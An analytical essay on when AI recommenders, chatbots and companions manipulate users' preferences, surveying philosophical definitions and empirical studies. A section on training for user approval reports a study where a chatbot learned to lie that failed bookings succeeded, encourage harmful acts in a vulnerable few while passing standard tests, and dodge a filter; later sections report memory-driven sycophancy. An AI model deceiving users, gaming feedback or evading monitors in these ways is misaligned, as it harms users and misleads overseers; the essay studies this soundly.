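# When to let an AI system manipulate your preferences, and whether to go on using it

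## The question and the terms it needs

Recommender systems, chatbots and personal agents choose much of what people see and adjust their choices to how each person responds. Over time they can change what the person wants, sometimes by means that look manipulative. Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, discussed this problem in "Are we being manipulated by artificially intelligent software agents?", an essay in the online magazine 3 Quarks Daily, which TU Delft's *Media contributions* page dates to 9 September 2019. Klenk does not hold that manipulation is always wrong. The essay therefore raises the question of when people might allow it, and leaves for later the decision whether to keep using a system that manipulates them.

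The two questions are hard to separate. Someone who decides to tolerate manipulation today will face the same decision next month. If the system has made them fonder of it by then, their wish to keep using it is partly a result of the manipulation, and it is unclear how much that wish should count.

### One evening of film recommendations

An intelligent software agent is a program that models its user, acts to reach a goal, and learns from how the user responds. The goal is to maximise a quantity chosen by the developer, such as clicks, hours watched, purchases or completed workouts. The model of the user can be crude, and the program doesn't have to understand the user to meet this definition.

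Take a viewer, Ana, who opens a streaming service at eight on a Friday. The catalogue holds thousands of titles and the screen has room for about ten, so the service has to pick. In simplified form, it fills the top slot with the title *a* that has the highest expected value:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{r} P(r \mid a, s)\, U(r)$$

Here *s* is what the service has on record about Ana, *r* is a response she might give, *P* is the estimated probability of that response, and *U* is what the response is worth to the service. Suppose a finished film is worth 1, an abandoned film 0.2 and an ignored film 0. A documentary that Ana has a 20% chance of finishing and a 10% chance of abandoning scores 0.22. A thriller with chances of 50% and 20% scores 0.54, so it gets the slot.

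Ana scrolls past the documentary, starts the thriller and watches to the end. The service records this, raises its estimates for thrillers, lowers them for documentaries, and makes a new offer before the credits finish. By midnight this has happened three times. Netflix says it works in much the same way, using feedback from every visit, including which titles a member starts, finishes and rates, to continually update its predictions of what the member will watch. Most large systems use learned shortcuts instead of working through every possible response, but the order of events is the same.

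*U* does not include whether Ana was glad on Saturday morning. The score can rise because the service gets better at finding films Ana already wants, or because Ana comes to want the films the service is good at finding. The formula does not distinguish between these. No engineer has to intend the change in Ana. A learning process that keeps whatever raises the score will keep a way of changing her if it happens to find one. How often real systems do this is an empirical question.

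The term "intelligent software agent" is neutral. A tutoring program that receives a point whenever a pupil masters long division fits the definition, and its goal may match the pupil's exactly.

The loop is also the reason to speak of a relationship, which here means only repeated, adaptive influence. Ana's service acts on her, registers the effect and acts again, and she adapts too, by learning what to click to get the evening she wants. A billboard influences thousands of drivers, but it doesn't change in response to what they do. Neither Ana nor the program needs to have feelings about the other. Repetition also changes the decision, because a person can renegotiate or end a relationship but can only complain about a single trick. By the hundredth evening, the service is influencing someone whom the first ninety-nine helped to form.

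### What the service can change

Ana's service can affect her in at least four ways, and complaints about "manipulative algorithms" often run them together.

A streaming service can change Ana's options, by dropping a film from the catalogue or making her sit through an advertisement first. It can change her beliefs with a label such as "most watched in your city", whether or not the label is true. It can change her behaviour, as when the next episode starts by itself and she watches it although she would rather be asleep. And it can change her preferences, meaning how she ranks one thing above another. A rough test for a change in preferences is to hold the options and the information fixed. Ana could be offered the same ten films as a year ago, with the same facts about each and no autoplay. If she chose the documentary then and chooses the thriller now, her ranking has probably changed.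 If she goes back to the documentary once autoplay is off, the service had changed only her behaviour.

But changing what people do can also change what they prefer. People who design interventions on behaviour often defend them by saying that they only influence what people do and leave every option open. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, think this defence misses something, because preferences and behaviour shape each other, and behaviour often comes first. People grow to like what they have been doing. They also tend to prefer what is easy for them, so a service that makes one kind of evening effortless can change how they rank their options without giving them any argument. On this view, a year of autoplay will probably change Ana's tastes, even if nobody at the company intended that.

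### Which of Ana's preferences

Suppose Ana watches thrillers, tells her friends she prefers documentaries, and concludes on reflection that she would like to watch less of everything. All three are preferences, and whether we judge the service to be good for her depends heavily on which one we use.

Ana's shown preferences are those an observer infers from her choices. Economists call them revealed preferences, and recommender systems depend on them. Quartz reports that Netflix gave up star ratings in 2017 in favour of behavioural data, such as what members click and how long they watch before giving up (the company still counts a thumbs up). Past behaviour predicts future behaviour well, but it is a flawed guide to what someone wants, and more data will not fix the flaw. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann from 2018 that, without assumptions about what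 counts as choosing well, no amount of observation can determine both how rational a person is and what the person prefers. If Ana is still watching a film at one in the morning, her viewing log is the same whether she wants the film more than sleep and is choosing sensibly, or wants sleep more and is choosing badly.

Stated preferences are what people say they want when asked. They can include wishes that a log of people's behavior misses, but people don't always answer candidly, and the wording of a question can change their answers.

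Reflective preferences are the ones a person would hold after careful thought, typically with full information, no pressure and enough time. Many writers treat these as the person's real interests. Franklin and colleagues point out that privileging calm reflection already expresses a preference about preferences, and that some people feel their true wants emerge when their emotions are strong. The reflective standard therefore isn't neutral, though it remains the natural place to look when someone's choices and statements disagree.

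A higher-order preference is a preference about which preferences to have or act on. For example, a man with a racist reflex may want to be rid of it. Franklin and colleagues distinguish this from a preference-change preference, which concerns how one's preferences may change. Ana might not mind becoming a person who loves thrillers, but still object to being changed by a countdown timer at midnight. Her neighbour might be delighted if some trick got him to like documentaries. To respect either of them, someone would have to ask how they are willing to be changed as well as what they want to like, because a viewing log doesn't record which methods they accept.

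### Between persuasion and coercion

Manipulation is usually explained by contrast with rational persuasion and coercion. Rational persuasion gives someone reasons to weigh, such as the fact that a documentary covers a strike her grandmother took part in. Coercion removes acceptable alternatives, as a threat does. Much influence does neither. A message such as "Leaving already? Your list will miss you" gives Ana no reason to stay and takes away none of her options, but it may well keep her there.

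Manipulation belongs somewhere in this middle region, and it is open to a moral objection that doesn't apply to ordinary persuasion. In *Digital Well-Being and Online Manipulation*, Klenk objects that writers too often use the concept coarsely, for whatever lies "in-between", and adds that it is unclear whether the influence of software agents is persuasive, manipulative or coercive. The middle region surely also includes innocent influences, such as a cheerful colour scheme or a well-timed joke, and philosophers disagree about what separates manipulation from them.

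### The systems in use in 2026

When Klenk's essay appeared, the obvious examples were feeds and recommendation lists. Those have since grown. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that 3.64 billion people use the company's apps each day. General chatbots now operate at a comparable scale. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese report of 3 December 2026 that relays Bloomberg. In February it had 900 million weekly users.

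The market for AI companions, chatbots that people use as a friend, partner or confidant, is smaller, and developers' goals there are sometimes unusually explicit. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta optimised the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger "directly for product engagement metrics". Each cycle began with a deployed model and a log of real conversations. Trained annotators ranked alternative replies by how engaging they were, a second model learned to predict those rankings, and Meta used its scores to train the next version. Meta also selected training examples partly by predicting whether a user would give a thumbs up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. Seven of eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024 raised engagement in week-long controlled tests, the best of them by 8.8% in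 breadth and 19.4% in depth.

This is the loop from Ana's Friday, except that much of the learning takes place between versions, from many people's pooled conversations. A user may therefore face a system that has adapted more to people like her than to her. The gains are also gains in behaviour, so a seven-day test of engagement cannot show whether people came to want these conversations more or just had more of them.

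Personal agents, which reached a mass public in the autumn of 2026, adapt to the individual much more closely and also act on the user's behalf. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents an agent that can book travel, fill in forms and negotiate for its user, remembers details mentioned only once, and makes suggestions unprompted. According to figures Zuckerberg gave in October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse in its first month and a half, and about a quarter of them use it on a given day. OpenAI launched its rival, Dots, in September. Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through any accounts the user connects, and that on 2 December OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to subscribers who pay $20 a month. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*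 promises that Dots "learn what matters to you" and find ways to help before the user asks.

These are launch announcements, so they are better evidence of what the companies intend than of how the products behave. They are still enough to show that both products fit the definition, since each keeps a model of its user, pursues goals and learns. The exact goals are harder to identify. Shopping is the most common use of Muse, and Meta plans to charge businesses a fee on the transactions Muse helps bring about. The fee gives Meta an interest in what people buy, but it doesn't show that Meta trains Muse to make them buy more.

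Both companies stress user control. Muse checks with the user before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and Meta lets people tell it to "forget" particular things. Asking for approval protects users well against unwanted purchases, but less well against a gradual change in what they think is worth buying. Ana saw ten posters and passed over nine herself, whereas an agent that recommends a single flight has already ruled out most of the options without showing them to her.

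### Who decides, and in what order

The user often makes the decision, but sometimes someone else makes it on the user's behalf, such as the parent of a twelve-year-old with an AI companion, or a daughter who manages the affairs of a father with dementia. The user knows firsthand what using the system is like and what it is for, but judges with preferences the system may have shaped. The system hasn't shaped the parent's or daughter's preferences in the same way, so they can notice a change the user has missed. However, they can mistake their own tastes for the user's interests. For example, a father who has never liked video games is a poor judge of whether a game has manipulated his son.

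Either of them can take the decision in the same order:

1. Identify the influence, and ask whether it is manipulation at all or only persuasion, convenience or a change in the options.
2. Find out what the system actually does to its user's wants, as far as anyone can.
3. If it does manipulate, ask whether that needs a justification and test the candidates, chiefly permission the user gave in advance and benefit to the user.
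4. Check the case against limits that hold whatever the user agrees to.
5. Continue, change the terms or leave, while allowing for the possibility that the system shaped the preferences behind the choice.

The steps put facts before justifications because a person who already enjoys a system can usually think of a reason to excuse it, and it helps to know first what the system does that needs excusing. The order is flexible. For example, a parent who discovers at the second step that an AI companion is urging a child to keep secrets can go straight to the last step.

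## Deciding whether an influence is manipulation

Dressing up for a job interview falls between rational persuasion and coercion, but few of us would call it manipulative. So Ana needs a test that separates manipulation from innocent influences like this one.

Philosophers have proposed several definitions of manipulation and agree on none. Robert Noggle surveys them in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), and separates what manipulation is from whether it is wrong. Noggle himself defends one of the definitions.

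### Hidden influence, trickery and pressure

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which affects people without their being aware of it or easily able to become aware of it. This definition fits framing effects well. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die, and most probably don't notice that the wording affected their choice. The definition also fits a common worry about online services, which have a lot of information about their users and reveal little about how they use it.

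But people often manipulate each other openly. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father Mike thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she cancels out of guilt. Janice can know exactly what Mike is doing and still give in. Klenk also points out that if manipulation must be hidden, a car dealer's flattery doesn't count as manipulation when the buyer sees through it. The verdict on the dealer then depends, oddly, on how alert the buyer was. A government that accepted this view might train the public to spot such tactics instead of restraining the dealers who use them.

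In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) still think manipulation is probably covert. On their view, people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they don't. That would mean Janice is being coerced, although nothing stops her from boarding the plane.

Noggle's early definition, from 1996, treats manipulation as trickery in a broad sense. A manipulator tries to make the target's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of a standard, for example by causing false beliefs or disproportionate guilt, or by drawing attention to something that hardly matters to the choice. Iago does this when he fills Othello with false beliefs and unfounded jealousy. Defenders of this approach disagree about whose standard applies. A coach who sincerely believes that laziness is shameful may try to make a runner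 feel ashamed without regarding that shame as faulty, even if it is excessive.

Nagging is the standard counterexample to the view that manipulation requires trickery. A teenager asks for a new phone forty times, and the parent buys it to make the asking stop. The parent knows what the teenager wants and hasn't been misled.

Nagging looks more like pressure. In a case from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes it clear that refusing a drug will upset the doctor, and the patient takes it for the sake of the relationship. The patient could have refused, so this isn't coercion, but refusing would have been awkward. Pressure can't account for every case, though, because Iago puts little pressure on Othello. Most writers who discuss pressure claim only that it is one way to manipulate. Defining manipulation as "trickery or pressure" covers nearly every clear case, but it doesn't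 explain why we use one word for two such different things.

### Three accounts from 2025

In his newer account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes it, Noggle tries to explain this by saying that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty state of mind, while pressure induces akrasia, which is acting against one's own better judgement. The parent, for example, thinks it best to refuse the phone and buys it anyway. Shlomo Cohen has questioned whether manipulative pressure works through akrasia, and the doctor's patient is a case where it may not. The patient may sensibly conclude that a good relationship with the doctor is worth taking a pill. The patient has then made no obvious mistake, although the doctor still applied pressure.

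Massimo Renzo holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they fail to do what they have reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason. The manipulator uses the target's judgement rather than switching it off. Othello thinks hard about what Iago shows him, and Iago's plan depends on this. Renzo's account captures the sense that manipulators turn us against ourselves. But it leaves unclear which reasons count, since a person's moral reasons, their self-interest and the reasons they believe they have can all conflict.

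Cohen thinks no definition of manipulation will cover every case, and treats it as a "cluster concept": influences resemble the clearest examples to a greater or lesser degree. The relevant features include getting into the target's head, exploiting psychological weaknesses, lack of transparency, effects the target doesn't want, and departure from what people expect in the situation. The metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism connects these features. Cohen is honest about borderline cases, but in many cases Ana will be able to conclude only that an influence is somewhat manipulative.

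### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk's account deserves a closer look because Klenk built it with software in mind. Klenk, in *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online*, first set it out in 2020 and argued from it that some software agents manipulate their users. With the definition tightened as in the 2021 paper, the argument runs:

1. One party manipulates another if and only if it aims to get the other to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregards whether that method shows the other reasons to do so.
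2. Some software agents aim to get people to do something, such as click or keep watching, because their score depends on it.
3. A program that only maximises this behaviour picks whichever method raises the score. It makes no difference to the program whether the method also shows users a reason.
4. The program therefore disregards whether its method shows users reasons, and so it manipulates them.

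Carelessness here means not caring whether the target sees good reasons. Iago plans with great care, but he is careless in this sense because he doesn't care whether Othello sees good reasons. Klenk imagines a typical manipulator thinking that they would have used the same method even if it had shown the target no reasons at all. This carelessness resembles the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of bullshit, which is talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true.

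The third step is open to question. Suppose Ana's service finds that she clicks on the strike documentary when a caption mentions her grandmother's union. The caption gives her a real reason to watch. Klenk considers a similar case, in which a nutrition app emails customers a reason to log their activities. Klenk replies that a program that gives reasons only because they happen to work is still aimed only at producing the behaviour.

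That reply is stricter than the thought Klenk attributes to the manipulator. If Ana responded only to good reasons, a caption without one wouldn't have raised the score, and the program wouldn't have chosen it. So the third step depends on the fact that things other than reasons also move people. Nobody seriously doubts this, but we can't tell from Klenk's argument how far it holds for a particular user and method, so we have to find that out separately.

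In 2020 Klenk also gave a quicker argument that all such software is manipulative by nature. Klenk reasoned that software detects only correlations, such as the one between being in one's late twenties and liking travel, and that an agent that can't grasp reasons can't aim to show them to anyone. The first premise looks weaker now that a chatbot can set out Ana's reasons for going to bed as well as most of her friends could. By *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), Klenk had become unsure of the conclusion for a different reason. If a machine can't care about reasons at all, perhaps it is neither careful nor careless, and the word "manipulative" doesn't apply to it.

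The 2022 chapter also offers a test based on the person being influenced. Klenk proposes that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice is an essential part of what explains it, whether or not anyone did the manipulating. A hostage who finds a piano in the cellar and comes to love playing has not been manipulated into loving it, because finding a piano in similar circumstances without being kidnapped would have had the same effect. Under this proposal, a person can be manipulated by a machine that has no aims, but applying the test requires knowing what people are entitled to.

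### Canteens and chocolate

Many influences count as manipulation on the carelessness account. Klenk includes a school board that displays healthy food more prominently so that pupils will choose it, and a mother who promises her son chocolate tomorrow if he goes to bed now. Both may care a lot about the children's reasons, but neither uses a method intended to show the children what those reasons are.

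The canteen verdict is defensible. The board can manipulate people by choosing which food to put at eye level, even though some food has to be there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry supports this with a good analogy. Passengers on a packed train can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle one of them to deliberately bump a rival for a job out of the door.

The chocolate example is harder to accept as manipulation. Daniel's mother openly offers him chocolate for going to bed, and he fully understands the reason this gives him. Klenk says elsewhere in the same chapter that trading is less manipulative than nudging, because someone who trades has to take the other side's reasons into account. The mother's promise looks like a trade, and if it counts as manipulation, it is hard to see why paying someone a wage doesn't.

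Klenk accepts that many commercial dealings will also count as manipulation, but replies that calling them that doesn't condemn them. Parents, for example, often manipulate small children permissibly. The 2020 chapter concedes only that such manipulation is slightly flawed, since persuasion would have been preferable if it had worked as well. This reply is consistent, but it makes the label less useful to Ana, who wanted it to identify influences she has some reason to object to. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) similarly concedes that if every generative system turned out to be manipulative, the concept could no longer separate legitimate uses from illegitimate ones.

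A broad definition of manipulation is still useful as a first filter. If it doesn't cover what the service did, because the service chose its method in order to show Ana reasons, she can probably stop worrying about manipulation. Otherwise, she should look further.

### Can a machine without intentions manipulate?

Most of these definitions mention what the manipulator intends, though the intention needn't be conscious. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her and makes them feel guilty without consciously meaning to. Joan still has motives, whereas a recommender system may have none, and its engineers may not have foreseen what it would learn to do.

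Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a post based on a paper by Jessica Pepp and colleagues, gives an imaginary example. An engineer builds an algorithm to suggest videos that people will find interesting, and measures interest by viewing time. Sympathisers and horrified viewers both keep watching extremist propaganda, so the algorithm ends up showing it to everyone alongside gun advertisements, a result the engineer did not foresee.

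Some philosophers would say that nobody has manipulated these viewers, because manipulation requires intent. Klenk mentions software that tests variants of a web page and automatically installs the one that performs best. A shop owner who wanted only more sales could end up with a page full of tricks that no one chose. On this view, the page would be manipulative only if a person had designed it, which is awkward because customers would see the same page either way.

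Sven Nyholm takes a middle position and calls such influence "manipulation-like". Ana may find that this term doesn't help her with her problem.

Another option is to drop intention from the definition, but then accidents count as manipulation. In the Cardiff post, a man who has been sober for three months sees a stranger who looks like his former drinking partner and is overcome by a wish to get drunk. The stranger has bypassed his judgement without manipulating him. Pepp and colleagues therefore add the condition that the tendency to bypass people's judgement must help explain why the feature is there. This rules out the stranger, whose effect on the man doesn't explain why the stranger looks that way. The algorithm still counts, because it shows propaganda partly to keep people watching longer than they would rationally choose to.

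Klenk reaches a similar view in the 2024 paper by interpreting carelessness, which Klenk had called indifference since 2022, in terms of function. A "watch next video" option is manipulative if its function is to make people watch and does not include showing them reasons. One can also trace the fault to people and call an algorithm manipulative if its designers took too little care to prevent it from becoming so.

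Carroll and colleagues use a less demanding notion of intent. They say a system intends an effect if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. This excludes a program that makes a manipulative move once while trying things at random. They admit that there is no agreed way to measure such intent, and that the companies best placed to look for it are reluctant to publish what they find.

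The choice between these answers affects who is to blame more than what Ana should do tonight. She can take from the dispute the question Pepp and colleagues ask about any feature: why is it there? That question has an answer even if the system has no mind.

### Three cases

Ana's streaming service starts the next episode after a ten-second countdown. She sees the countdown, knows how to stop it, thinks she should go to bed, and watches anyway. The company kept the feature because it increased viewing hours.

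Ben has asked a running app to get him fit. When he skips a session, it messages him, "You promised. Are you giving up again?" He feels ashamed and goes for a run. The developer tried several messages and kept the one that got the most people to run.

Carla says good night to her AI companion, and it replies that it will be lonely without her. Suppose it will not in fact be lonely. Carla knows she is talking to a program, but she feels guilty and stays for another hour. The developer trained the companion to prolong conversations.

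The table applies each definition to these cases. Where a definition requires an intention, the developer's purpose in keeping or training the feature counts as the intention.

| Test | Next episode starts by itself | Coach shames Ben | Companion says it will be lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No, the countdown is visible | No | No, if Carla recognises the appeal to guilt |
| Trickery | No | Only if the shame is excessive | Yes, her guilt doesn't fit the facts |
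| Pressure | Hardly any | Yes | Yes |
| Carelessness about reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Induced mistake | Yes, she acts against her own judgement | Only if the shame is excessive | Yes |
| Agency used against reasons | Doubtful, since it works by inertia | Yes, if he runs only to escape the shame | Yes |
| Cluster of features | Weak resemblance | Moderate resemblance | Strong resemblance |

Philosophers would argue about some of these entries. A defender of the hidden-influence view could say that Ana sees the countdown but not how strongly a default influences her, so the view needs to specify exactly what has to be hidden. The newer accounts disagree about Ben. He thinks he ought to run and he runs, so if his shame is fitting, Noggle can find no mistake. Renzo can still object that Ben did the right thing for the wrong reason. The accounts come closest to agreeing about Carla's companion,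 which is not manipulative only by the hidden-influence test.

Small changes in the facts can change the verdict. If Ana had planned a late night, autoplay would not lead her into a mistake. If the developer had written Ben's message to remind him of a goal he had set, the app might pass the carelessness test with the same words. Klenk similarly notes that "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or an ordinary conversation. A screenshot is therefore seldom enough to tell whether an influence is manipulation. Klenk suggests comparing the system's output with what it would have produced if its aim had been to show this user reasons, and treating a difference as a sign of indifference. For Ben, the alternative might be a note that he has missed three sessions and his race is in May.

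In the 2024 paper, Klenk treats training generative systems to influence people as a possible future use. Nie and colleagues describe Meta doing something close to this later that year, with engagement as the explicit target. When a company publishes its target, users have much better evidence about why a feature exists than they could get from the conversation.

### When people dispute the label

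Ana and her friends may never agree on whether autoplay is manipulation, but Barnhill argues that for many practical purposes they don't have to. They can name the specific feature that prompted the charge and ask whether that sort of influence is a problem. For example, autoplay begins an episode Ana hasn't decided to watch, Ben's coach uses shame, and Carla's companion claims a feeling it doesn't have and makes leaving feel unkind. Each of these descriptions suggests a remedy, which is more useful than a charge of manipulation that implies only that something should stop.

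There is some evidence that people find it easier to recognise manipulation than to define it. Klenk reports an unpublished 2021 experiment with Xun Liu and Jeff Hancock in which laypeople read short descriptions of standard cases, including Othello's. They agreed that the cases were manipulation but differed significantly over whether the victim had been deceived, harmed, played or unconsciously influenced.

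Naming the feature makes work harder for regulators, who would like one rule for manipulation but would have to write several. It is a useful discipline for a parent or a daughter judging on someone else's behalf. The writer Sarah Skwire accused two economists of seeing manipulation wherever poorer people made choices that the economists wouldn't have made. A father who dislikes video games can make the same mistake. If all he can point to is that his son likes the game, he hasn't yet found manipulation.

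## Finding out how a system changes what its users want

A father who suspects that a game is manipulating his son has to find out how it affects what the boy wants. Research can help if he checks whether each study measured beliefs, behaviour or preferences, since most experiments measure only beliefs and behaviour.

There are four main ways in which a system could change preferences themselves, and one product can combine them all.

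### Selective exposure and repetition

A system may change what people like by choosing what they see often, because people tend to like things more after repeated exposure (the mere-exposure effect). *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) applies this to recommenders, with the example of a user who has no interest in sport but may come to appreciate sports clips after repeatedly being shown them. Most of the relevant experiments used advertisements, pictures or video. In one of them, exposure had a smaller effect when it drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. Repetition can also make people like something less, because pleasure fades as they get used to it (hedonic adaptation).

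There is less direct evidence from recommenders than one might expect. Several of the experiments collected in *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024) measured what people consumed. In one, searches and sales were more varied among customers of the furniture shop Wayfair who saw its recommendations than among those who saw only popular items, but this doesn't show whether anyone's taste in furniture had changed. *SimUSER* (2025) comes closer to measuring a change in taste. Language models played the users of a recommender that offered only action and horror films, and they rated those genres higher after scrolling through more than twenty pages, though this isn't evidence about people.

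The best evidence comes from politics. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned active American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks. People who moved to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and crime. A change in how people rank issues is closer to a change in preference than what most studies measure. The researchers detected no effect on party loyalty.

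Moving people off the algorithm did not produce a matching shift back. The algorithmic feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. This may also help explain an earlier null result. Bocconi University's *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics Right*, which puts the number of participants at nearly 5,000, notes that turning off Facebook's algorithm during the 2020 election had no measurable effect on political attitudes. Facebook's algorithm may already have influenced users by then.

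Ana can observe some of this herself. She can count the genres on her home screen and compare the screen with a friend's. She can also go through the accounts she follows or the titles she has saved and ask how each got there. She can't see which films the service passed over or why one title outranked another, because only the operator has those records.

### Feedback loops that reward a weakness

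Exposure has more influence when the system adjusts it to how the user responds. Suppose that after midnight Ana finishes 80% of the episodes that play automatically, but would finish only 30% of those she had to choose. If a finished episode scores 1 and anything else scores 0, autoplay averages 0.8 and waiting for her to choose averages 0.3. The service benefits from her tiredness without having any concept of it, and each late night adds data in favour of autoplay.

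Franklin and colleagues warn that such a loop can escalate out of control and, over time, change what the user prefers. Many recommenders cannot detect this change. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) points out that common algorithms assume fixed preferences. If Ana's tastes shift, such an algorithm will treat its new estimate as a more accurate measure of tastes she had all along.

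A field experiment shows how hard these loops are to predict. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that wanted its users to sleep more. For a randomly chosen group, the platform gave a higher ranking between one and five in the morning to videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. During the campaign week, late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the reminders stopped.

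Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the recommender discovered a taste users already had. They argue that it had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they would have watched, so it collected too little data to correct itself. The reminders supplied that data, and the recommender then added more celebrity content to those users' feeds. The results do suggest that the recommender adapted, and that persuasion or novelty alone doesn't explain the effect. But watching more celebrity videos at three in the morning doesn't show that people would say the next day that they prefer them to sleep.

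A user in this experiment could have noticed going to bed later, but couldn't have known that the sleep reminders were part of the cause. Finding that out required comparing thousands of people who got the reminders with thousands who did not, and only the platform could do that. Ana's own evidence is limited to when she meant to stop, when she did, and what was on the screen in between.

### Training on users' approval

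Chatbots can change what users want in a way that older recommenders could not, because developers can train them to write whatever wins approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of such training. A chatbot talked to simulated users, who rated each conversation thumbs up or thumbs down. Training then made the approved replies more likely and the others less likely, and the cycle repeated with the updated chatbot.

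The chatbot behaved well at first but learned to do harm within a few rounds. It encouraged simulated users who wanted to take drugs or steal. When a flight booking failed, it told the customer the booking had gone through, because admitting failure tended to get a thumbs down. When users were considering trying something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks.

In a further test, only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify them from cues about their character and treated everyone else properly. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) showed no difference from the original model. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations stopped the lies about bookings,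 but the chatbot learned to talk customers out of travelling instead.

These results show what the method can produce when some users reward the wrong things. Language models played all the users, and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble, so the results don't measure how often commercial systems have learned the same habits.

In a later study from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of real people's judgements about chatbot replies to see whether the preferred reply in each comparison was also the more agreeable one. In HH-RLHF, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 35.5% of cases and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

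That weakens the idea that people simply teach chatbots to flatter them, but it doesn't remove the worry. When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the gap in Chatbot Arena was 23.4 points in favour of agreement, while in Community Alignment it was 2.3 points against. Chatbot Arena collects votes from the public on an open platform, whereas Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values. The danger of training on approval therefore depends a good deal on who gives the approval and what they think they are judging. Developers also use automated judges, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a judge instructed to reward qualities such as supportiveness raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 points compared with one instructed to play them down. The researchers had chosen those qualities because they seemed likely to cause the problem.

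None of this measures a change in anyone's preferences, but such a change is still plausible. A person who is half inclined to quit a job, and hears every evening that quitting would be brave, may end up wanting it more. Carla can check whether her companion encourages whatever she is leaning towards by asking it the same question from both sides. If it says one day that she is right to stop seeing her sister, and another day that she is right to keep seeing her, its answer depends on how she asks and is no guide to what she should do. Comparing notes with friends is less reliable, because a system that treats only a few people this way will behave well with most of her friends. The operator can see which ratings were used in training, and can compare how the system treats different kinds of user.

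### Personalisation from long memory

A system with a long memory can fit its replies to one person. Gârbacea (2026) makes a reasonable case for this in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, arguing that a model trained on averaged judgements serves an average user who doesn't exist, and serves people with unusual needs worst. Gârbacea concedes that personalisation brings risks of manipulation, filter bubbles and "value lock-in", but considers them manageable if some safety limits hold for everyone. Lock-in is easy to overlook because nothing appears to happen. If a service remembers that Ana loves thrillers and keeps recommending them, it may prevent a change in taste that would otherwise have come with age.

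Several studies find that memory makes chatbots more agreeable. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 American students, who made about 90 requests each. They then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without this material, and checked whether the replies acknowledged any wrongdoing by the user. A memory profile summarising the user raised excessive agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

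Bhattacharjee and colleagues found something similar across 14 models. Putting a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. Even a conversation with somebody else's persona raised it, whereas long neutral analytical text lowered it slightly, so the cause seems to be personal material rather than length. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared memory systems, which extract notes from past conversations, with models that had access to the conversations themselves. The memory systems were more sycophantic, and much of the increase came from extracting the notes. For example, the software may record a remark Carla made in a bad week as a fact about her and leave out the context.

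*PersistBench* (2026) defines memory-induced sycophancy as what happens when a stored belief or trait skews an answer towards the user, although the question calls for a neutral, factual answer that doesn't depend on who is asking. By this definition, remembering that Ben has a bad knee and suggesting a shorter run is not sycophantic.

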